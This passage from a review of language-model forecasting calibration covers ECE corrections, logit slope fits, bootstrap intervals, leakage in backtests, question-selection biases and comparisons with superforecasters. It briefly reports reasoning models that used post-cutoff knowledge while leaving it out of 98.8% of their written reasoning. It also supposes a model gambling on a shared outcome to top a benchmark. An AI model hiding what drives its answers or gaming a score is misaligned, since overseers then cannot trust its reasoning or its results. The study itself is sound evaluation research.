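One remedy is to estimate the part due to chance and subtract it. This is simplest with squared gaps, because the expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the sampling variance of the observed frequency. That variance is roughly o_k(1 − o_k)/(n_k − 1). In Nel's data the average squared gap is 0.0198, and about 0.0072 of that is due to chance. Subtracting this and taking the square root lowers the typical gap from 0.141 to 0.112.

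*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a correction for ordinary ECE that simulates new frequencies for each bin around the observed ones, measures how much this raises the average gap, and subtracts the increase. The corrected value can be slightly negative for a well-calibrated model. Without a correction, a test for miscalibration rejects calibrated models too often.

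Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method uses equal-count bins and adds more until a bin with higher forecasts has a lower observed frequency than the one before it. This assumes that events with higher forecasts really are more likely, so any reversal must be noise. In their simulations, the subtraction method was more accurate for calibrated models and the bin-adding method was more accurate for miscalibrated ones. Both were less biased than standard ECE, and equal-count bins did better than equal-width bins throughout.

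Another approach is to drop bins. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models for the probability that biological hypotheses were true. To estimate the observed frequency at a forecast of, say, 0.70, they averaged all the outcomes, giving most weight to questions with forecasts close to 0.70. They averaged the gap between forecast and estimated frequency over all the questions. They preferred this measure because ECE depends on the number of bins and their edges.

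Smoothing replaces the problem of choosing bins with that of choosing a width, as *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) points out. The width determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. Igoe and colleagues set it from the number and spread of the forecasts, with a minimum of 0.02. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a fixed width of 0.05 to make its results easier to compare with earlier binned ones.

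Smoothing also has a theoretical justification. If a forecaster says 0.5 for every question and half of them resolve yes, its calibration error is zero. Moving each forecast by just 0.001, to 0.501 for questions that resolve yes and 0.499 for the rest, raises the unbinned error to 0.499, because every question at 0.501 resolves yes and none at 0.499 does. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) instead measures the distance from the forecasts to the nearest calibrated set, which here is 0.001. It shows that a smoothed error, in which nearby forecasts must get similar weights, tracks this distance closely.

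### Slope and intercept

None of these measures shows whether a forecaster is overconfident. For that, it is more useful to fit a curve with two parameters to the forecasts and outcomes. Write logit(p) for the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The curve is

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p),

where p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one. The fit picks the a and b that give p′ the best log score on the resolved questions.

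The *slope* b measures how extreme the forecasts should have been, relative to how extreme they were. A calibrated forecaster has b = 1 and a = 0. If b is below 1, the forecasts were overconfident, and if it is above 1, they were underconfident. For example, a forecast of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With b = 0.5 and a = 0, the corrected odds are the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.1 becomes 0.25. The *intercept* a moves every forecast in the same direction, down if a is negative.

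Fitting the curve to the ten bins in Nel's data gives a slope of about 0.48, with a standard error of 0.09, and an intercept of about −0.28. The fitted curve turns a forecast of 0.95 into 0.76 and one of 0.05 into 0.16. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts on these questions were therefore clearly overconfident and somewhat biased towards yes. The slope is a single number estimated from all 300 questions, so it is less sensitive to luck in individual bins than the ECE is.

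The same curve can serve as a correction. *Platt scaling* fits

p′ = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b × s)))

to a model's score s, and if the score is logit(p), this is exactly the curve above. *Temperature scaling* divides the logits by a single number T, the temperature. For a yes-or-no question this gives

p′ = 1/(1 + exp(−logit(p)/T)),

which is the same curve with a = 0 and b = 1/T. A slope of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a temperature of 2.

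Temperature scaling leaves 0.5 unchanged and moves all other forecasts either towards 0.5 or away from it. It cannot help a forecaster who says 0.80 and 0.20 when the right probabilities are 0.70 and 0.10, because both forecasts need to come down. Platt scaling can correct both exactly, with a = −0.68 and b = 1.10.

Neither method can improve discrimination on yes-or-no questions, since a positive b leaves the forecasts in the same order. If a model is overconfident about politics and underconfident about sport, both methods still apply the same correction to every forecast of 0.8. A smooth curve also can't follow a reliability diagram that rises and falls several times. Kumar and colleagues add that a scaled forecaster can be less calibrated than it appears, because its forecasts can take any value and errors within a bin can cancel. They suggest replacing each corrected forecast with the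 average for its bin, which leaves a limited number of values to check.

Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so anyone fitting the curve must first move them inwards. Igoe and colleagues, who use log-odds to study how models revise their probabilities, limit probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. When many forecasts are 0 or 1, this limit can noticeably affect the slope.

### Confidence intervals and forecasts that share an outcome

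The *bootstrap* is a standard way to put an interval around any of these numbers. From 300 resolved questions, it draws 300 at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the ECE or slope. After a thousand or more draws, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models on the same questions, the bootstrap uses the same draw for both and records the difference each time. This removes the luck they share, such as an unusually hard set of questions.

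For ECE, the bootstrap has the same bias as the estimate, because every resample adds more noise. Igoe and colleagues include a forecaster that always predicts 0.5 on a set where half the hypotheses were true. Its measured error is zero, but its bootstrap interval runs from 0.003 to 0.019, which excludes the estimate. They use such intervals to compare models but warn against reading them as the likely range of an error close to zero. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) instead bases its interval on a corrected estimate of the squared error.

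The chance level comes from a different simulation, which keeps the forecasts but draws new outcomes as if each forecast were the true probability. A question forecast at 0.7, for example, resolves yes in about 70% of the draws. Repeating this many times gives the ECE values that a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have obtained on the same questions.

Both procedures treat questions as independent, but often they are not. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,736 forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup, but these covered only 104 matches, each forecast 84 times by seven models under various conditions. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, so if a favourite loses, nearly all 84 forecasts of that match score badly.

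If m forecasts share an event and their errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the errors were independent. With m = 84 and r = 0.9, this factor is about 76, so the 8,736 forecasts provide about as much information as 115 independent ones. Schröder and colleagues therefore resample whole matches, keeping all the forecasts of a match together. None of their 21 comparisons between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

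Different questions can also depend on the same event, as the hundred questions about one conclave did. Nel's set includes 11 questions about cryptocurrencies, all resolved within the same 46 days, and a single fall in prices could have decided several of them. Nel limits each recurring series to two questions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The remedy is again to resample in groups, by event or by period. Choosing the groups takes judgement, and groups that are too small will make the interval too narrow.

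### Comparing two versions of an overconfident model

Raw ECE can be a poor guide to how training changed a model. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026), a study of self-training, started from a small model that was right on 57.3% of multiple-choice questions with an average confidence of 96.3%. Almost all of its ECE of 0.391 was overconfidence. Anything that lowers such a model's confidence will lower its ECE, even if the change is unrelated to whether its answers are right. Further increases in confidence can barely raise its ECE, because confidence is already near its maximum.

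Starting from a calibrated version of the original model is more informative. An evaluator can fit a correction to the original model on half of the questions, then apply the same correction to both the original and the retrained model on the other half. The *drift* is the retrained model's corrected confidence minus its accuracy. A positive drift means training made the model overconfident relative to its calibrated start, and a negative drift means training made it underconfident. Sumit and colleagues found one kind of training that would have looked like a clear success by raw ECE alone, which improved by 0.072, but it had a drift of −0.190.

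The slope can measure the same thing for forecasts. If the original model has a slope of 0.5 and the retrained one 0.4, both with an intercept of zero, applying the original model's correction to the retrained model leaves a slope of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, because training has made its forecasts more extreme than that correction allows for.

Raw ECE is still the right measure for someone who uses the model's confidence figures without correcting them, since a model that moves from 96% confidence to 80% has become less misleading for them. Drift matters for working out what the training did, or whether an existing correction still works. Drift also depends on how good the first correction was. In Sumit and colleagues' study, the corrected original model still had an ECE of 0.074 on questions left out of the fit.

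### What to report

A single ECE value leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. The table gives more figures for Claude Opus 4.5, some calculated from Nel's bins.

| Figure | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Questions | 300, at most two from any recurring series |
| Base rate | 40% |
| Reliability diagram | Ten bins with 16 to 42 questions each |
| ECE | 0.120, standard error about 0.025 |
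| ECE expected from chance | 0.058 |
| Slope | 0.48, 95% interval about 0.31 to 0.66 |
| Intercept | −0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.227, against 0.240 for always forecasting the base rate |
| AUROC | About 0.69 |

Based on these figures, the forecaster had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, but lost most of the benefit because its probabilities were too extreme. The standard error is probably too small and the interval for the slope too narrow, because both were calculated as if the questions were independent.

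Publishing the diagram with its counts also lets readers catch mistakes. Nel gives an ECE of 0.395 for another model, GPT-5.2. That model answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, but only one of its stated probabilities was below 0.5. It evidently often gave its confidence in the answer "no", and Nel scored that as the probability of yes, so the ECE is a poor measure of the model's calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 123 probabilities of 0.5 or more but answered "yes" only 109 times, so a few of its forecasts may have the same fault.

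## How the choice of questions can make calibration look better or worse than it is

More resolved questions reduce the part of calibration error that comes from chance, but not the part that arises when the way researchers collect questions favours one outcome or when the forecaster can find the answers. Paleka and colleagues list many ways these problems can arise with language models. They could not prove that fixing the flaws would lower any published score, but later studies have measured several of the effects.

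### Questions that could resolve early in only one direction

Suppose a researcher running a backtest in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the date of the test can work out that the question must have resolved no. Paleka and colleagues call this *logical leakage*. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a set that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 had resolved early in this way, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another set, the share was at least 10%.

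Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far can make a forecaster look worse calibrated than it is, unless it exploits the tendency of early resolutions to be yes. Imagine 100 questions about whether various events will happen within ten years, each with a true probability of 30%. If five of the events happen in the first year, only those five questions will have resolved by then, all of them yes. Events correctly forecast at 30% will then appear to happen 100% of the time. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes this effect and documents it in data from Metaculus.

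On each of these early questions, a forecast of 0.30 has a Brier score of 0.49, while a model that works out the answer scores 0. If such questions make up 3.8% of the set, this difference changes the average score by 0.019, slightly more than the gap between superforecasters and the best models on ForecastBench. Evaluators can avoid this by using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, which usually means waiting for its deadline and rules out most long-range questions.

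### Search results from after the forecast date

Many researchers rely on a search engine's date filter to keep pages from after the cutoff date out of a backtest. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. A language model graded about 100 pages per question on how much information they revealed from after the cutoff. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the cutoff, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. People also graded 134 of the pages, and the model gave the same grade 76% of the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

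Later information got past the filters in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 had entries up to 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Even a correctly dated page can leak later information if the search engine ranks it highly because of what happened afterward. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently.

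El Lahib and colleagues then took 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. On these questions, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. The effect on a whole question set would be smaller, because they chose only questions with leaked answers.

Leaks can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a model gives 95% on 60 questions and 45 of them (75%) resolve yes, a gap of 20 percentage points. If it also gives 95% on another 40 questions because it found the answers, and all 40 resolve yes, the total is 85 out of 100 and the gap falls to 10 points.

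Filtering out pages that obviously contain later information helps, but it misses some. It also removes the original versions of those pages, which forecasters could have read at the time and which may have pointed to the wrong answer. Using only pages saved before the events is safer.

### Outcomes in the training data

Controlling the search results does not help if the model learned the outcome in training. Some researchers therefore tell the model to ignore everything it knows from after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. They compared questions that resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff with questions that resolved after all the cutoffs. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two groups.

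Some of the remaining gap may be due to difficulty, because the later questions were further from January 2023. But Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data did not, scored 0.204. The two scored similarly on questions that neither could have seen. Reading the models' reasoning is not a reliable way to check whether they used later facts. The reasoning models in the study avoided mentioning such facts in 98.8% of their written reasoning, yet their gap was larger than that of the other models.

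The standard test for memorised outcomes is to compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this test can't separate memory from legitimate knowledge. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any of the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, because a model has more information about the world close to its cutoff. They also prove that more questions would not solve the problem. If a model's Brier score before its cutoff is 0.15, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1.

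Measuring the leakage therefore requires outside information, and they suggest two sources:

- **A known cutoff date.** Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually across the cutoff, while memorised outcomes stop there. A sudden jump in the Brier score at that date measures the leakage close to it.
- **A clean comparison model.** This is a model that can't have seen any of the outcomes but whose legitimate knowledge fades in the same way. For example, if the tested model's score worsens from 0.15 to 0.20 across the cutoff and the clean model's from 0.19 to 0.22, the estimated leakage is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. The adjusted score is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17.

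A faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. Suppose a model without leakage would assign a probability of 0.4 to an event that happened, and memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7. Its Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09, and this drop is three quarters of what it would gain from knowing the answer. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a share w(2 − w) of the Brier score.

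To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on text that included news-style documents about 988 resolved questions. The text was the same for both, except that only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The gain with 64 documents was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Both methods need care. The jump at the cutoff was 0.052, about twice the true average leakage of 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" and worsened its forecasts on later questions.

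Among current models, only GPT-5.5 showed a clear sign of leakage. Its scores jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff when compared with forecasts that related models had made in real time, but one side of this comparison had only 60 questions. A second comparison, with other companies' models, gave a jump of 0.034. Four leading models, including GPT-5.5, showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs in this second comparison, but it could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11, so smaller leaks could remain in any of them. The adjustment corrects only an average score, so it can't show which points of a reliability diagram are wrong.

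### Questions written from news, and filters that use the outcome

Researchers can produce large question sets by having a language model write questions from news articles. These questions tend to resolve yes, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would have given this a probability near zero, but it resolved yes. A set with many questions like this makes good forecasts look far too low.

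A news-based question set can also reward forecasters for recognising how its questions were made. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from one such set and gave it no articles to read. It was right on more than 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right on only 55% of questions from Metaculus and 59% of those from Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. A forecaster that has learned to expect yes from very specific questions could look calibrated on the news-based set but give probabilities that are much too high on questions from forecasting sites.

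Some researchers add versions of the questions altered to resolve the other way. This balances the outcomes, but they are still questions nobody would have asked in advance. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) draws on fixed monthly news archives, which solves unreliable dating but not the bias in what newspapers report. Bosse and colleagues avoid looking back by having their system write its questions before the events happen.

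Filtering questions can introduce a similar bias, even when people wrote the questions in advance. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on resolved markets from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. In the original pool, 83% of the yes-or-no markets resolved no, so the researchers selected 216 markets, 106 of which resolved yes. This stops a model from doing well by always answering no, but it multiplies the odds of yes by about 4.8. If the selection depended only on the outcome, events that happened 20% of the time in the original pool would happen 54% of the time in the balanced set. The probabilities of a forecaster who was calibrated on the original pool would look far too low, with an intercept of about 1.6. Brier scores on this set can still help compare models, but they don't show whether a model's probabilities would be right on ordinary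 markets.

The same team also scored how strongly Reddit posts supported the side that won, and kept only the markets where that support was strong. This filter probably removes many surprising outcomes, which would make confident forecasts look better than they should.

One of the filters in Forecast-Dojo can make calibration look worse than it is. Ye and colleagues drop events for which the market's probability of the actual outcome averaged above about 95%, because these seem too easy. Suppose the market puts 100 events at 97% and 97 of them happen. The filter would drop those 97 and could keep the three that didn't happen, so events at 97% would appear never to happen. This filter and another for uninformative price movements together removed 45 of the 423 test events remaining at that stage. Dropping every event that the market puts above 95% or below 5% on the forecast date, whatever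 its outcome, would remove easy questions without this bias.

### Copied crowd forecasts

Many test questions come from sites that also publish a crowd's forecast or a market price, which a model may have seen in training or in its search results. A model that repeats the market price has the market's calibration. That may be all a user needs, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on a question without a market. Repeating the price also makes comparisons between models and people circular.

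One option is to hide the market price from the model, as Forecast-Dojo does, though articles in the archive may still quote it. ForecastBench (2025) tests models on market questions both with and without the crowd's forecast. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the price and measuring how much each model improves on it, so that a model that copies the price scores zero.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) looked for the weighted average of market price and model forecast that best predicted outcomes. On a set of heavily traded markets, the market price was more accurate than the system's forecast, but the best average gave the forecast about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. This is evidence that the system was not just copying the market price.

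### Gambling on a shared cause

An election can decide many questions at once. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win, and a test has many questions about the following year's policies. Each policy has a two-thirds chance of going ahead if party A wins and a one-third chance if party B wins. The right forecast before the election is 0.5 for every question. A gambler who assumes that A will win forecasts 0.67 instead. With enough questions, the results approach these values:

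| Forecaster | Brier score if A wins | Brier score if B wins | Average Brier score | Calibration error if A wins | Calibration error if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.5) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Gambler on A (0.67) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.33 |

The gambler has a worse average score, but half the time it beats the honest forecaster and looks perfectly calibrated. The honest forecaster looks miscalibrated whoever wins. If another model gambles on B, one of the two gamblers will always beat the honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues use this kind of example to argue that the top model on a benchmark may rank first because of a lucky bet.

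This can happen even if no model gambles on purpose. If many models lean in different directions, those whose lean happened to match the result will rank higher. It is unclear whether current models bet consistently on one outcome. People do sometimes gamble, and the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest described choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning.

More questions about the same year don't help, because they all depend on the same election. The test needs several periods with different forecast dates, so that each major event is uncertain in only one of them. With five periods, a gambler would have to guess five 50-50 elections correctly to look good in all of them, a 1 in 32 chance.

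### Wrong resolutions

If a resolver flips a share η of outcomes at random, events with a true probability p will appear to happen with frequency

η + (1 − 2η)p.

If 3% of questions are resolved wrongly (η = 3%), events with a 99% probability appear to happen 96% of the time, and events with a 1% probability appear to happen 4% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore looks overconfident. An error rate of 3% is realistic, since Paleka and colleagues cite rates of 1% to 5% for questions resolved with an AI search tool.

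Wrong resolutions also reward *clamping*, or keeping all forecasts within limits such as 4% and 96%. Suppose an event has a 99% chance of happening and 3% of labels are wrong. The honest forecast of 99% has an expected log score of −0.191, while a forecast of 96% gets −0.166. A forecast of 99% loses 4.6 points whenever the recorded answer is no, and the errors make this about four times as common. A forecast of 96% is close to the probability that the resolver will record a yes, but it understates the probability that the event will happen. The Brier score also favours clamping here, but by less than 0.001.

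Paleka and colleagues work out the best limits on forecasts under the log score when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lower limit is 2η/(1 + 2η), where η is the error rate, so with 3% errors the forecaster should stay between 5.7% and 94.3%. Keeping to these limits improves the average log score by only 0.002, because few of the questions have true probabilities near 0 or 1. The gain is larger in sets with many near-certain questions.

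Real resolution errors are not random. For example, a resolver that overlooks obscure events will record too many "no" answers. Checking by hand took Bosse and colleagues an average of 13 minutes per question, or about 325 hours for their full set of 1,499. Checking only the 131 questions on which their three main resolving agents disagreed would take about 28 hours, but would miss any errors that all three made. Another option is to check every question with an extreme forecast. Checking only those where the forecast seems to have failed would introduce a new bias, because it would correct the errors that hurt the forecaster's score and leave those that improved it.

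### Live questions and frozen archives

Live questions avoid leaks but are slow. They still allow copying, gambling and wrong resolutions, and they favour events that happen early if scoring starts before the deadlines. Frozen archives are faster, but they prevent leaks only if the documents are dated correctly and the models' training ended before the events.

Hindcast's archive contains about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Every search or lookup checks that a document is older than the forecast date. Newer models have to be tested on newer markets, but the archive is fixed. Most of the current test markets closed after the archive ends, with a median gap of 23 days between the last available evidence and the close. The evidence is also limited to 20 English-language communities, where fans' excitement about a song, for example, can mislead a model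 about the song's chances of topping the charts.

Forecast-Dojo uses 18.8 million news articles, so it covers more formal reporting, but its dates are less certain. About 59% of the articles have a publication date, 28% a modification date and 13% only the date when a program saved the page. The saving date is the safest, since the saved text can't contain anything later. An article dated by its publication may have been edited before the program saved it, so it may contain later information. Ye and colleagues therefore stop forecasting two days before an event closes and use a language model to screen the 15 most relevant articles per event for leaks, though a forecasting model may still find other leaks.

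All twelve models in their test have a reported cutoff or release date before the test period began on 1 March 2026, but GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff was only two weeks earlier. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months between the cutoff and the test period, or using the model's release date instead of its cutoff. Only 230 of the initial 13,920 events remained after selection. The test is also expensive to run. GPT-5.5 cost $5.85 per forecast when it researched each date afresh, or almost $19,000 for all 3,188 forecasts.

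The two approaches work best together because saved live forecasts can serve as a clean comparison for later backtests, as they did in Zhang and Stadie's test of GPT-5.5.

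## How well calibrated current models' forecasts are

As of late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems score about as well as the best human forecasters. It is less certain that their probabilities match how often events happen, because the largest comparisons rank forecasters by overall score and the studies that measure calibration are smaller.

### Overall scores

ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

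By July 2026, several systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value for each system, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are consistent with equal accuracy but do not prove it.

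ForecastBench generates some questions by applying templates to economic, financial or other data, and takes the rest from forecasting sites and prediction markets. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above superforecasters on the market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events. However, forecasters can see the market price on these questions, and Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten that price by more than chance could explain.

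The human forecasts are also old, since superforecasters last took part in 2024. The institute extrapolates from their results with a statistical method that it expects to become less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same.

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and bots the same live questions. A bot is a program that researches a question, usually with one or more language models, and submits a forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The bots finished 0.26 points per question behind, with a p-value of 0.935. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teams' probabilities for the actual outcome.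 If the professionals gave that outcome 70%, a deficit of 0.26 points means the bots gave it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the deficit was 20.03 points, which in the same example means the bots gave it 57%.

The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly six points on either side of the result, so either team could have a modest lead. Among individuals, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held three of the top five places in the Summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August.

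### Why equal scores can hide miscalibration

Probabilities that are typically off by 10 percentage points worsen a forecaster's Brier score by only 0.1², or 0.01. That is half the gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters in October 2025, and slightly better discrimination would make up for it. A system can therefore match superforecasters' Brier score while being noticeably worse calibrated.

The leading entries are also more than single models. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. Even if the system's final probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the individual models' forecasts might not be.

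### Overconfidence on Kalshi questions

Nel tested five models from late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, on 300 Kalshi questions. Nel gave each model a question and its resolution criteria, but no search results, and told it to be calibrated. The model had to answer yes or no, then rate its confidence that the answer was "yes" from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence in its answer | Gap (points) | Wrong when over 90% confident | Numbers of 50 or more | "Yes" answers | Published ECE |
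|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 20.8% | 123 | 109 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 14.7% | 257 | 96 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31.1% | 222 | 81 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 27.7% | 299 | 69 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% | 180 | 72 | 0.297 |

Nel concludes from the ECE figures that calibration varied threefold among models with similar accuracy. But three of the other models' results have the same scoring fault as GPT-5.2's, which counted confidence in the answer "no" as a probability of yes. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, answered "yes" only 96 times but gave 257 numbers of 50 or more. Only 31% of the questions where it gave a number above 90 resolved yes, but when it was more than 90% confident in its own answer, it was right about 85% of the time. Most of the threefold range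 probably reflects how often each model gave its confidence in its answer instead of the probability of yes. The same fault undermines Nel's finding that four of the five models did worse than a constant forecast at the base rate.

The confidence and accuracy columns avoid this problem, because confidence there is the larger of the stated number and 100 minus that number. By this measure, all five models were overconfident, by 4.5 to 16.0 points. The standard error is a little under 3 points, so the gap is clear for four of the models, but Claude Opus 4.5's could be due to chance. The curve fitted to the log-odds of Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts is better evidence that it was overconfident, because its slope is about 0.48 and perfect calibration would give a slope of 1.

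All five models are now a generation or more old, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5 had the same problem. Tao and colleagues found that events it put at around 5% happened 38% of the time, even though it had search results to work from.

### More reasoning

Nel also concludes that extended reasoning worsens calibration, because GPT-5.2 ran at its highest reasoning setting and had the largest ECE. The scoring fault is a more likely explanation for that ECE. Even without the fault, comparing different companies' models could not isolate the effect of reasoning.

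A better test varies the amount of reasoning within one model. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compared standard and higher-reasoning versions of eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament. The higher-reasoning version scored better in all eight pairs. If reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, but the pairs are not fully independent because they share the same questions. However, the tournament score does not separate calibration from discrimination.

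Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured stated confidence directly, using questions where the model gives a short free-text answer, such as a name, and the probability that it is right. They made Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained for forecasting, answer immediately by inserting an empty block in place of its reasoning. Its stated confidence on each question was nearly the same with or without reasoning, but its accuracy was 1.9 percentage points higher with reasoning, which is the opposite of what Nel's explanation requires. On two thirds of the questions, the immediate answer was also the one the model gave most often after reasoning.

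### Better-calibrated probabilities inside the model

If a model settles most of its forecast before it starts reasoning, its internal state might hold better probabilities than the ones it writes. As a model processes text, it computes arrays of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads them without changing the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on past questions to predict whether a model's answer would turn out to be right, then compared the probes' probabilities with those the model wrote on new questions.

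| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The smaller Eternis model's stated confidence was close to its actual accuracy below 50% and too high above it. When its stated confidence was about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 75% it was right only 44% of the time. The probe's confidence matched its accuracy across the whole range.

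The comparison favours the probe, however, because the probe was trained on outcomes, while the stated confidence was not adjusted to fit them. For the Eternis model, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling of the stated confidence might have improved calibration as much, without access to the model's activations.

The GLM models provide stronger evidence, because their probes also had a higher AUROC than their stated confidence. This may have been because the models sometimes wrote an answer or a probability in the middle of their reasoning, where the probe could pick it up. When Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the probe's advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero. GLM-4.5-Air's activations therefore contained information about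 its chances of being right that its stated confidence lacked.

In a separate test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues did fit corrections to the alternatives. On the original Qwen3-8B, the probe had an ECE of 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best alternative. On a version trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe's ECE was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.125 for corrected stated confidence. A probe may therefore help less once a model has learned to state its confidence well.

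### Football forecasts without a consistent bias

Schröder and colleagues' study of the 2026 World Cup found no consistent miscalibration. Its seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made live forecasts of the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win in each of the 104 matches. The main results exclude Claude Fable because 668 of its 1,248 requests failed.

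The Brier score in this study adds the squared errors for all three outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. A forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667. The models scored between 0.506 and 0.546. With web search, two hours before kick-off, Gemini scored 0.497 and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498.

Schröder and colleagues averaged the seven models' probabilities and plotted them against outcomes to check calibration. The curves roughly followed the diagonal but deviated in several ranges. Averaging could hide errors if some models were overconfident and others underconfident, but the models' forecasts were so similar that the average was probably close to most of them.

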